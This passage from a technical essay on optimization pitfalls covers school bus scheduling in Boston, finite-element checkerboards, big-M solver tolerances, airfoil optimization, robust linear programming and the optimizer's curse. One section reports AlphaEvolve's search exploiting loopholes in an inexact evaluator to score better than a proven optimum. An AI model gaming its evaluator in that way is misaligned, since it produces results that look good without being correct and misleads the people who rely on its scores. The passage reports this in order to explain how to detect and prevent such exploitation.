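At Gap the omission hurt the company by its own measure, so a trial could show that the schedules needed correcting. The dispute over school start times in Boston was different. A school bus can make several trips each morning if schools start at different times, so start times affect how many buses the district needs. In 2017 Boston Public Schools held a competition to redesign its bus system. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two MIT doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won.

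The team then helped the district plan new start times. Besides bus costs, its model accounted for teenagers' need for sleep, special education programmes and the unfairness of existing start times to poorer families, according to Ito in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the plan was expected to raise the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94%, and to cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. It would require 84% of the city's 125 public schools to change their times.

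Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) describes an elementary school whose start would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. One mother had chosen the school partly because it started late. Her children's father worked nights and spent time with them in the mornings. She started a petition against the plan, which the Jamaica Plain Gazette reported had 10,499 signatures. The petition asked the district to decide by what was healthy for children, "not what is healthy for the bus budget". The district dropped the plan on December 22, 2017.

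On the same day, Ito and a colleague published an article arguing that people should blame the city's political process, not the algorithm. The modellers later told him he did not have the whole story and showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. The existing times already harmed many poorer families, and Ito came to think that the new plan was better for most people. Bertsimas later said that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children, K-12 Dive reported.

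In a statement on the website of the parents' group QUEST, the Boston NAACP and two other civil rights organizations called Boston's plan for school start times "not racially equitable" and said it was likely to harm children of colour. Parents and students quoted by the Boston Teachers Union in *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* rejected equity and savings as "excuses" and wanted the district to begin by respecting families. People could agree on every start time and bus cost in the model and still disagree about how to weigh a teenager's sleep against a four-year-old's early morning. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) observes that the algorithm made such choices stark.

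The plan may have omitted a cost as well. Families had arranged their lives around the old times, and a large change would disrupt them even if the new time was reasonable. Ito writes that the team could have added constraints to prevent some of the extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30 p.m. Limiting each school's change to one hour would have ruled out the move from 9:30 to 7:15. But it would also have protected schools that already had the best times, which the district wanted to share more fairly. Adding a delay cost to a crew schedule can make the whole airline better off, but this limit would have helped some families at the expense of others, so the decision belonged to the city and not to the modellers.

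Delarue and Martin took a different approach in San Francisco, where they worked with Zhen Lian. Lian writes in a summary of the project that policymakers understand the objectives but cannot solve the optimization problem, while researchers can solve it but do not understand the objectives. The team's algorithms therefore found thousands of reasonable schedules, and officials used interactive tools to choose among them, according to the Darden School of Business. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the redesign the district adopted saved more than $5 million a year.

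This is encouraging, but San Francisco is not a clean test of whether such tools prevent protests. A California law required later start times, so the district could not keep its old schedule indefinitely, as Boston could. A student poster, *Surprise?* (2023), reports a survey in which families rated the new times 3.26 out of 5 on average, slightly better than neutral. Asian families averaged 3.41 and African American families 2.98, so even a schedule that officials had picked by hand did not suit every group equally well.

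## Checking that the calculation itself is not being exploited

A model with the right objective, constraints and data can still produce a bad plan, because the computer may evaluate them inaccurately. Engineers can seldom solve the equations for a bridge or an aircraft wing exactly, so their software solves simpler ones. The approximation may be good for nearly every design but poor for a few, and an optimizer compares so many designs that it is likely to find those few.

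### Checkerboards in structural design

Topology optimization is a method for deciding where to put material in a part. An engineer divides the available space into small cells and specifies the loads, the supports and the total amount of material, and a program searches for the stiffest layout. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (Papadopoulos, 2025) analyses a common version in which each cell has a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), and its stiffness is roughly proportional to ρ³. A half-dense cell uses half the material of a solid one but has only about an eighth of the stiffness, so the best layouts consist mostly of solid and empty cells.

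Engineers expect such a program to produce something like a truss, with clear bars and gaps. The simplest programs often fill whole regions with solid and empty cells in a chessboard pattern instead. A real part with this pattern would be almost useless, because solid squares that meet only at their corners can pivot there.

The fault is in how the program calculates stiffness. It uses the finite element method, which divides the part into small pieces called elements. In the simplest version, each cell is one square element with a node at each corner. The program calculates how far the nodes move and interpolates the movement between them, which keeps the edges of every element straight. Rahmatalla and Swan (2004), in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, credit work from 1995 with showing that such elements make a checkerboard look stiffer than it is. That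 work treated the pattern as a single uniform material and calculated its stiffness when it could deform only in the ways the elements allow.

The error follows from the forces at a single node. Suppose someone stretches a large checkerboard evenly, so that each node moves in proportion to its position. Every solid element is then under the same strain and pulls equally hard on its corners. Four elements meet at each node inside the sheet, with the two solid ones diagonally opposite. Their pulls on the node are equal and opposite, so they cancel, as do those of the two nearly empty elements. Since every node is in balance, the program accepts even stretching as the solution. Every solid element carries a full share of the load, and the sheet appears half as stiff as solid material.

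A layout that is half solid can be at most half as stiff as the solid material. Parallel bars reach this limit when the load pulls along them, but they have almost no stiffness across. In the calculation, a checkerboard of solid and empty cells appears to reach it in every direction, and it scores four times as high as a uniform sheet of half-dense cells. In a real checkerboard, the strain would concentrate around the corners where the solid squares touch. Elements with straight edges cannot deform that way, and ruling out ways for a structure to deform can only make it look stiffer.

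### Comparing the pattern with an ordinary design

The same problem occurs with heat flow, where it is easier to check because the exact conductivity of a checkerboard is the square root of the product of the two materials' conductivities. If the solid cells have a conductivity of 1 and the "empty" ones a millionth of that, the checkerboard's exact conductivity is 0.001. With one four-node element per cell, the flows at each node cancel as the forces did, and the computed conductivity is 0.5.

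An engineer who didn't know the formula could keep the layout fixed and split each cell into more elements. The table compares the result with the result for an ordinary design of parallel bars running in the direction of the heat flow.

| Layout, half solid | 1 element per cell | 4 elements per cell | 16 elements per cell | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
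| Bars along the flow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two designs tie in the original calculation. Refining the mesh once lowers the checkerboard's value by more than a third and leaves the bars' value unchanged. The error shrinks slowly, so the checkerboard's value is still far too high even with 16 elements per cell, but the engineer can see that the original tie was false without knowing the exact answer.

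The refinement works only if the layout stays fixed. If the cells shrink along with the elements, each cell is still a single element, and the optimizer can produce a finer checkerboard with the same false value of 0.5.

### Removing the checkerboards

One remedy is to use elements with eight or nine nodes. These can deform in more ways, so they overestimate the pattern's stiffness less, but they take more computing time. Rahmatalla and Swan note that mild checkerboards have appeared even with these elements. Better elements also don't stop the best layout from depending on the mesh. Papadopoulos explains that without further restrictions, the layout's beams become ever thinner as the mesh gets finer.

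A density filter deals with both problems. Before calculating stiffness, the program replaces each cell's density with a weighted average of its own density and those of the cells around it. Suppose the cell itself has a weight of one half and each of its four neighbours has a weight of one eighth. In a checkerboard, a solid cell then gets a density of ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 0 = ½, and an empty cell also gets ½. The whole region becomes half-dense, with an eighth of the stiffness of solid material instead of the half that the calculation wrongly gave it, so the pattern loses its advantage.

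The engineer has to choose how far the averaging extends, and Rahmatalla and Swan point out that the design depends strongly on this choice. An older filter smooths the derivatives that guide the search instead of the densities. It also suppresses checkerboards, but according to *Introduction to Topology Optimization*, the documentation for the topoptlab software package, it changes the objective to stiffness under a different theory of elasticity.

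Papadopoulos proves that with a density filter or a penalty on abrupt changes in density, finite-element designs can get arbitrarily close to any isolated optimum of the exact problem as the mesh gets finer. This is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular run will find the best design.

Rahmatalla and Swan tried assigning densities to the nodes instead of the elements. Density then varies continuously across the part, so neighbouring elements cannot alternate between solid and empty. But as with Dantzig's bran and molasses, preventing one bad answer allowed another. When they designed a beam on a coarse mesh of 60 by 10 elements, the program produced layers and islands of material that were hard to interpret. These faded on finer meshes, and limiting the total length of the design's edges removed them even on the coarse mesh.

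### Using a depot without paying for it

Rounding can cause a similar problem in integer programs, where some quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a company can open a depot for $50,000. Each truckload it sends through the depot saves $1,000, and it has at most eight truckloads to send. Let x be the number of truckloads, and let y be 1 if the depot opens and 0 if it does not. The model is:

Minimize 50,000y − 1,000x

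subject to x ≤ 8, x ≤ My, x ≥ 0, and y = 0 or 1.

The constant M must be large enough not to restrict x when the depot is open. When y = 0, the constraint x ≤ My keeps the depot unused. Opening the depot costs $50,000 and saves $8,000, so the best plan is to leave it closed.

Now suppose the modeller sets M at 1,000,000 to be safe. Because computers round, solvers accept a value as whole if it is close enough. Gurobi's default tolerance is 0.00001. A y of 0.000008 therefore counts as zero, but M × y is 8, so all eight truckloads can use the depot. The model charges 40 cents for a $50,000 building and reports a net saving of $7,999.60. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* shows this behaviour in an example with the same M, where x reaches 9.999 while y counts as zero.

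The same documentation says that the solver doesn't deliberately search for such solutions, but ordinary cost minimization can lead to one. Solvers usually begin by letting y take any value between 0 and 1, and since y costs money, the cheapest choice is the smallest value that permits the shipments, x/M. If y were clearly fractional, the solver would branch, solving the problem separately with y = 0 and y = 1. But CPLEX, another commercial solver, does not branch on a variable that is already within the tolerance, according to *Slightly Infeasible Integer Variables* in its manual.

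The amount that can pass through a closed depot is M times the tolerance, so the main remedy is a smaller M. With M = 1,000,000, 10 truckloads can get through, and with M = 1,000, 0.01 of a truckload can. The best choice here is M = 8, the most the company could ever send, because sending eight truckloads then requires y = 1. *Numerical accuracy*, a guide for users of the AMPL modelling language, advises keeping such bounds within 10,000 if possible and never above the reciprocal of the tolerance, which is 100,000 here. Even at 100,000 a whole truckload could get through, so the modeller still has to consider what one unit of x means.

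Tightening the tolerance also reduces the leak, but Gurobi warns that this can't remove it entirely. Modellers who cannot find a smaller M can state the rule directly as "if y = 0, then x = 0", which many solvers accept. This may give a more accurate answer but often takes longer.

To check a finished plan, the modeller can round y to exactly 0 or 1, fix it there and solve again for the other quantities. For most plans this changes almost nothing. Here, rounding y to 0 forces x to 0 and the whole saving disappears. Gleixner (2024), in lecture slides on numerical accuracy, observes that a solution with small errors is an exact solution to a slightly different problem, although people hope it is close to an exact solution to the original. In this example, depots are nearly free in that different problem.

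Checking only the optimal value would not be enough. Gurobi's engineers took a test problem and randomly changed the units of its variables, which should make no difference. When they changed the units by factors of up to ten million, the solver reported the same optimal value to ten digits, but it also warned that the solution violated the original constraints by as much as 839,220.

### Wings tuned to the sampled conditions

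An aircraft has to fly well over a range of conditions, but a program can calculate its drag at only a few of them. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) examines what happens when an optimizer works from such a sample. Drela started with an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, that he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He used a program to adjust its shape to minimize drag at a single lift coefficient, a measure of lift relative to the wing's area, the airspeed and the air density.

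The drag at that point fell by 13% according to the text, or 16% according to the figures printed beside it. But when Drela calculated the drag over the whole range, he found an improvement only very close to that point. The more freedom he gave the optimizer to change the shape, the narrower the useful range became, and he judged the new airfoils worse in practice than the original.

The cause was a small bump that the optimizer had added to the surface. On this kind of wing, the airflow separates from the surface and then reattaches, leaving a bubble of slow air that adds drag. The bump filled this bubble, but the bubble moves as the lift changes, so at other lift coefficients the bump was in the wrong place and increased the drag. When Drela minimized the average drag over two lift coefficients, the airfoil had two bumps, and with six it had six. The extra drag between the sampled lift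 coefficients shrank but did not disappear. He wrote of the optimizer's "almost devious cleverness", although the program only changed the shape in ways that reduced the calculated drag.

Drela blamed the formulation of the problem, not the optimizer. This is clearly right for the single-point version, which leaves out most of the conditions the aircraft will meet. The six-point version is closer to a numerical error, because its objective approximates average drag reasonably well for a smooth airfoil but poorly for one with a bump at each sample point.

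A second example, for a jet airfoil, shows that more samples can produce a real improvement. Optimizing at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound) cut the drag coefficient by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. Most of the gain was close to that speed, and drag rose considerably at lower speeds. Drela then optimized at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76. The resulting airfoil still had a significant bump for each speed, but the bumps were much less severe than those on the Daedalus airfoil. He considered it an attractive improvement on the original, apart from a few features of its shape.

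He concluded that the number of sampled conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design parameters. This takes a lot of computation, because each condition needs its own airflow calculation. Designers can instead allow fewer parameters, at the risk of excluding the best shapes. In *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Padula and Li propose keeping many parameters but choosing each change of shape to prevent severe losses between the sampled conditions.

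### A search that beat a proven optimum

Inexact scoring has caused the same trouble in recent AI systems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In this system, a language model writes and revises programs, a separate evaluator scores what they produce, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluator instead of genuine solutions.

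In the clearest case, the problem was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large network can contain, given its share of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. The system had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area meant a better score.

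The system's area was smaller than the area under the proven optimum. A straight line between two points on an arc passes below the arc, and the search had placed its points where the lines cut off as much area as possible. For example, a network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two thirds of the links must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. At a link share of 0.6, the straight line between these two points gives 13.3%, but the true minimum is 14.2%.

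Georgiev and colleagues fixed the evaluator using two proven facts. As the share of links rises, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. From each point, they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve is never above any of these lines. At 0.6, the two points in the example now give 22.2%, which is above the true minimum, and the search can lower this figure only by supplying better networks. The new score was still an approximation, but its errors could only make a solution score worse. With this change, the search converged on the correct curve.

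An earlier attempt at another problem had failed in a similar way. The system could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated its integrals numerically. The search always ended with highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores because of errors in the integration. The researchers say if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave much less room for such errors.

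They also guarded against inexact scoring in other problems. When looking for seven cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to fall inside a fixed cube, so that nearly parallel cylinders could not pass because of rounding errors. For a problem about overlapping triangles, they calculated areas with geometry software and checked them separately by sampling many points. For another problem, they compared a fast evaluator using rounded arithmetic with a slower one using exact fractions.

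A surprising score can also reveal a human mistake. In a problem about polynomials, the search fell short of the result the researchers expected, and they found they had overlooked a condition in their analysis.

### Recomputing the chosen design

The same test applies to checkerboards, depots, airfoils and networks. Someone recalculates the chosen design's score with a finer or independent method, and does the same for a few ordinary designs, such as existing products or layouts that an engineer drew by hand. Let f̂ be the quick calculation, g the careful one and x̂ the chosen design, with higher scores being better. The chosen design's score then drops by f̂(x̂) − g(x̂). If this drop is much larger than the drop for ordinary designs, the optimizer has probably exploited an error in the quick calculation. In the heat example, splitting each cell into four elements lowers the checkerboard's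 score by 0.19 and doesn't change the score of the bars.

If every design loses about the same amount, the quick calculation overestimates performance but may still rank the designs correctly. The engineer can then keep the chosen design and lower its estimated performance. The engineer needs the ordinary designs for comparison to tell this harmless bias from an exploited error.

The careful method must not share the flaw that the optimizer may have exploited in the quick one. Calculating the checkerboard's stiffness to more decimal places with the same elements would give the same false answer. A better airflow model run only at the six original conditions would not reveal all the harm done by Drela's bumps.

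It is also risky to make the careful calculation the new objective and trust its scores without another check, because a search may find errors in that calculation too. When the careful method is slow, a sensible compromise is to search with the quick one and recompute only the leading designs. If those designs all fail, the quick method needs repair, since searching further with it will probably turn up more of the same kind. Two accurate calculations will agree on a wrong answer if both use the same wrong figure for the strength of the steel, so errors in the data need a separate test.

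## Testing whether the plan survives small errors in the data

The nominal optimum is the plan an optimizer finds when it treats every number in its model as exact. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested what happens to such plans when the numbers are slightly wrong. They used 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of mostly real problems that developers use to test their solvers.

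Nothing in the files marks which numbers are uncertain, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski needed a rule, which they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002). They treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equality constraint or equalled a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. A coefficient of 1, for example, often reflects the structure of a problem. They treated all other coefficients, such as 8.598819, as uncertain, because they probably describe technical processes that nobody can measure so precisely.

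The rule guesses which numbers are uncertain, and it can be wrong. It would count the number of kilograms in a pound, 0.45359237, as uncertain even though it is exact, and would count a rough estimate of 0.3 as exact. Exempting equalities also makes the test milder, because almost any error breaks an equality.

They then kept each nominal optimum fixed, randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by 0.01% and checked the constraints again. They measured violations as a percentage of the constraint's right-hand side, so a plan that delivers 40 when a constraint requires 100 violates it by 60%. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, report that at least one constraint was violated by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 problems, and by more than 100% in six of those. The largest violation was 210,000%, in a problem called PILOT4.

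### One constraint of PILOT4

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387405. Eight of those variables are above zero in the nominal optimum. Seven have uncertain coefficients, and the eighth has a coefficient of exactly 1.

| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the plan | Contribution to the sum | Effect of a 0.1% error |
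|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₈₈₀ | 1 | 104,958.32 | 104,958.3 | none |
| x₈₂₇ | −8.598819 | 6,240.49 | −53,660.8 | 53.7 |
| x₈₇₀ | −1.712592 | 14,250.00 | −24,404.4 | 24.4 |
| x₈₇₁ | −0.401597 | 25,910.01 | −10,405.4 | 10.4 |
| x₈₂₈ | −1.88789 | 3,624.61 | −6,842.9 | 6.8 |
| x₈₄₉ | −0.031883 | 174,397.04 | −5,560.3 | 5.6 |
| x₈₂₆ | −15.79081 | 255.61 | −4,036.3 | 4.0 |
| x₈₂₉ | −1.362417 | 18.20 | −24.8 | 0.02 |
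| Total | | | 23.4 | 104.9 |

The seven negative contributions cancel all but 23.4 of a positive one of nearly 105,000. If the seven uncertain coefficients are all really 0.1% larger in size, the sum falls by 104.9, which is about 450% of the requirement. (The 2002 survey gives 450% for errors of 0.01%, but that is a slip, since the worst case at that level is about 45%. The violation of 210,000% must therefore come from another of PILOT4's constraints.)

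Seven errors will rarely all push toward violating the constraint, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew each error at random between −0.1% and 0.1%, 1,000 times. The constraint failed in half of all draws, and by more than 150% in 18% of all draws. They report a mean violation of 125%, but that figure matches the printed coefficients only if the average is limited to draws in which the constraint fails. Over all draws, the mean is about 63%.

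Ben-Tal and colleagues conclude that the nominal plan is "practically meaningless", but the percentages alone don't justify a conclusion that strong. A shortfall of 105 is large compared with a requirement of 23.4 but tiny compared with the quantities in the plan, and how much it matters depends on what the constraint represents. If the missing units are cheap to buy elsewhere, the plan may still be good.

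### Why the errors grow

A smaller example has the same weakness. A company can buy up to 1,000 units of x at $5 each and sells y at $6 each, subject to 10.01x − 10.00y ≥ 10. Each extra unit of x allows about one more unit of y, which adds about a dollar of profit, so the optimizer chooses x = y = 1,000 for a profit of $1,000. The left side of the constraint is then 10,010 − 10,000 = 10, the minimum allowed. If the true value of the first coefficient is 0.1% lower, the left side falls to 9,999.99 − 10,000 = −0.01, and the plan violates the constraint.

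A plan at a corner meets some constraints exactly, so a small error can make almost any such plan violate one. The violation is large only when big terms cancel. A modeller can calculate its maximum size by adding up the sizes of the uncertain terms in the constraint and dividing by the right-hand side. This ratio is 1 for the labour limit in the television factory (120 ÷ 120), about 2,000 in the example above and about 4,500 for constraint 372. Multiplying it by the relative error gives the worst violation as a fraction of the right-hand side. An error of 0.1% in the labour needed for each television would make the factory exceed its 120-hour labour limit by at most 0.12 hours.

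A plan with a high ratio would be unsafe even with perfect data, because people can't carry out a plan exactly. Using 0.1% too much of an input has the same effect on a constraint as a coefficient that is 0.1% too low. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, in which the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring. The antenna should respond almost evenly to signals from nearly overhead and as little as possible to signals from lower angles. With the amplifications exactly as designed, the strongest unwanted response was 0.018, compared with 0.9 to 1 for the wanted response. When they simulated 100 antennas whose amplifications were off by up to 0.1%, the unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536. Errors that small can produce a response of 536 only if the rings' separate contributions, ignoring their signs, add up to at least 536,000 and cancel almost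 completely in the exact design.

In some models, a tiny change in the data can also leave no feasible plan at all. For example, the constraints x + y = 1 and x + y + z = 1 force z to be zero. If the second 1 becomes 0.9999, z would have to be -0.0001, but variables in these models normally can't be negative. In *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming*, Im and Wolkowicz (2022) trace this instability to variables that are zero in every feasible plan. They propose a way to find and remove these variables before solving, and demonstrate it on NETLIB problems.

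### Fragile plans and flattering errors

Fragility is different from selection, which led the factory's optimizer to choose more Astros when their estimated profit was too high. The NETLIB plan fails because it leaves too little margin for ordinary errors. The test adds these errors after the optimizer has finished, so the search can't have favoured them. They are as likely to help as to hurt, and constraint 372 is satisfied with slack in half of the draws.

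Fragility and selection also need different remedies. A margin helps protect a fragile plan against small errors in the data. Selection tends to make the chosen plan's estimated value too optimistic, so that estimate needs correcting, for instance by shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards an average.

Real data can cause both problems at once. Suppose the company in the small example chooses among ten suppliers, each with its own estimate in place of 10.01. It will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, and the constraint will then fail more than half the time. The NETLIB test adds errors only after the optimizer has chosen a plan, so it probably understates how often nominal plans fail in use.

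### Building a margin into a constraint

Robust optimization looks for the best plan that satisfies every constraint for all data within a stated range, known as the uncertainty set. (Pessimistic scoring in AI training is a related idea.) Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, shows that a modeller can build the robust version one constraint at a time. Suppose a constraint is

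a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ b,

and each true coefficient aⱼ may lie anywhere between āⱼ − δⱼ and āⱼ + δⱼ, where āⱼ is the figure in the model. For a given plan, the worst value of aⱼ is the lowest one if xⱼ is positive and the highest one if xⱼ is negative. Either way, the term falls by δⱼ|xⱼ|. Since the coefficients vary independently, all these falls can happen together. The plan therefore satisfies the constraint for all the data in the range exactly when

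ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ − (δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ|) ≥ b.

Absolute values are not linear, but the modeller can replace each |xⱼ| with a new variable uⱼ and require −uⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ. A uⱼ larger than |xⱼ| only makes the constraint harder to meet, so the replacement doesn't change which plans qualify. The robust version is still a linear program that an ordinary solver can handle. A. L. Soyster studied this version in 1973.

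In the small example, errors of up to 0.1% in both coefficients turn the constraint into 9.99999x − 10.01y ≥ 10. The company still buys 1,000 units of x but sells only 998 of y, and its profit falls from $1,000 to $988.

Guarding against every coefficient being as wrong as possible at the same time is often excessive. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a budget, Γ, for how many coefficients in a constraint may be wrong at once. The margin is then the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ| instead of the sum of them all. Setting Γ to zero gives the nominal constraint, and setting it to n gives full protection.

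How much this reduces the margin depends on the constraint. For the nominal plan in PILOT4, a budget of two requires a margin of 78.1 in constraint 372, not much less than the 104.9 required to protect against errors in all seven coefficients, because two terms dominate. If a constraint instead has 100 terms that can each shift by up to 1, full protection requires a margin of 100, while a budget of 30 requires a margin of only 30. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chance that they add up to more than 30 is less than one in a million. However, if the same badly calibrated instrument produced all 100 numbers, the errors could all go in the same direction, and a margin of 30 would be too small.

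### What protection costs

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski wrote that robust plans for the NETLIB problems "nearly lose nothing in optimality". At an uncertainty of 0.1%, the objective got worse by less than 1% in every problem. But Roos and den Hertog point out in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (2018) that some of the study's robust plans had objective values up to 10% worse than the nominal ones.

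The two figures are compatible because the second is for an uncertainty of 1%, ten times as large. At that level, 27 of the 90 nominal plans severely violated some constraint. The small example behaves in much the same way:

| Error in each coefficient | Left side for the nominal plan, worst case (must be at least 10) | Units of y in the robust plan | Profit of the robust plan | Loss compared with $1,000 |
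|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | $1,000 | none |
| Up to 0.1% | −10.01 | 998.0 | $988 | 1.2% |
| Up to 1% | −190.1 | 980.2 | $881 | 11.9% |

The loss can therefore fairly be called "nearly nothing" when the data are accurate to three digits, but not when they are accurate to two. The share of profit lost also depends on how large the profit is. If x cost $5.90 instead of $5, the nominal profit would be $100, and protection against errors of 0.1% would still reduce it by $12. If a contract required at least 990 units of y, no plan could guarantee them under errors of 1%. Roos and den Hertog warn that the robust version of a real problem can also have no solution.

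Protecting the antenna against errors meant giving up more performance. Allowing for errors of 0.1% in every ring raised the unwanted response from 0.018 to 0.110. A less strict version, which treats the errors as random and ignores very unlikely combinations, raised it to 0.065. In the model, this is still more than three times as bad as the nominal design, but nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018.

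Part of the loss in the objective comes from treating every constraint as unbreakable. Suppose two depots must stock up before they know their demand, which will total at most 100 units. All of it could arrive at either depot, so the robust plan stocks 100 at each. A company that can tolerate a total shortfall of 50 needs only 50 at each. Roos and den Hertog use this idea to limit the expected total violation across all constraints. In some problems, full protection against errors of 1% worsened the objective by over 4%, while their method removed more than half of the violation and worsened the objective by 0.1%. Another approach, light robustness, caps the loss in the objective and then finds the plan with the smallest violations.

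### Choosing the range

The uncertainty set is itself a model that someone has to choose, and it can be wrong. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski count this choice among the method's major challenges. The guarantee holds only inside the set, so a plan that allows for errors of 0.1% is not guaranteed to work if the errors are 0.5%. A robust version of Dantzig's diet that let each food's water content vary by 1% would still have prescribed vinegar. A range for the coefficients also doesn't help with a limit that nobody wrote down.

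How a modeller writes a constraint can also matter. With exact data, 10.01x − 10.00y ≥ 10 is equivalent to 10.01x − 10.00y − s = 10, where s ≥ 0 is the spare amount. But if the plan must fix s in advance, no single value of s satisfies the equation for a range of coefficients, and the solver will report that no robust plan exists. Nemirovski gives a similar example and shows that the inequality is the right form.

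Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that specifying a range requires less knowledge than the main alternative, stochastic optimization, which assigns probabilities to the data. For a single problem like PILOT4, they argue, someone might know how measurements scatter around the true values, but stochastic optimization requires the probability of the true values given the measurements. Estimating a joint distribution for many numbers also tends to take an unrealistic amount of data. A planner who is unsure of the range can widen it, just as engineers make the bars of a bridge 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require.

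This is convincing when the errors come from an instrument of known accuracy. It is weaker for a forecast of next year's demand, where the width of the range may be as much of a guess as a probability would be. Robust plans can also hold up when errors fall outside the range, but this is not guaranteed. In both antenna designs, the unwanted response stayed below 0.12 when errors reached 2%, twenty times what the designs allowed for. A planner who can't justify one range can solve the model for several, as in the table above, and see how much each extra degree of safety worsens the planned result.

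Often the uncertain numbers are predictions, such as travel costs that a company predicts from the weather and traffic. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, train the prediction model and the robust decision together. They add a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of the squared quantities in the plan, which is equivalent to guarding against all prediction errors up to a certain overall size. With the penalty, the plan changes gradually instead of jumping between corners, which the factory's plan did at $15 per Astro. With a γ of 0.1, the factory would make 24 Astros at a profit of $15 each and 32 at $16, and would reach 60 only at $19.50.

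Tan and colleagues judge the prediction model by the actual cost of the resulting plans, not the accuracy of its predictions. In experiments on transport and investment problems, their method did better than the alternatives or about as well, including one that added the robust step only after training. The better plans often came from less accurate predictions. The method's advantage was clearest when there were few data, the plan had many quantities to decide, or the prediction model had the wrong form.

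Their theory does not determine how cautious a plan should be, because the planner chooses γ. The method also allows for errors only in the objective and assumes the constraints are exact, so it would not have protected the plan for PILOT4.

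## Correcting the estimated value of the best option: the optimizer's curse

A plan that leaves nothing out, is calculated accurately and survives small errors in the data can still be worth less than the model estimates, because of how it was chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who take estimates at face value and pick the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

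### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a company has n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ. Smith and Winkler use "true value" for what analysts would calculate with unlimited time and money, so good or bad luck after the decision doesn't count. The analysts have only estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Each is unbiased, so E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ, where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the analysis. The proof is a single chain:

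E[μ(chosen)] ≤ μ(best) = E[V(best)] ≤ E[V(chosen)].

Here "best" means the option with the highest true value, and "chosen" means the one with the highest estimate. The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one. The equality holds because the best option's estimate is unbiased. The last step holds because the chosen option's estimate is always at least as high as the best option's. The difference between the chain's two ends is the expected disappointment, which is zero only if the best option always gets the highest estimate.

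The proof holds regardless of how the errors are distributed, whether they are independent, or how many options there are. It therefore also covers linear programs with infinitely many plans, such as the television factory's, where the chosen plan's estimate was $20 too high on average. But the proof requires unbiased estimates, and a model of the wrong form can add bias that the corrections below do not remove.

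### How large the disappointment is

The case of two equally good options is easy to work out. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average of the two estimates is right on average, and the distance between them averages 1.13σ. The higher estimate is therefore too high by 0.56σ on average. With more options, the disappointment grows, but ever more slowly:

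| Equally good options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

For the company that surveyed customers about forty equally good designs, the highest forecast will be too high by 2.16 standard errors on average. If each survey measures profit per set with a standard error of $5, that is an overestimate of nearly $11.

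Options rarely have exactly equal true values. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The spacing and the disappointment are measured in standard deviations of the error. The last column comes from comparing the corrected figures with the original ones.

| Spacing of true values | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Part due to choosing a worse option |
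|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all are equal | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

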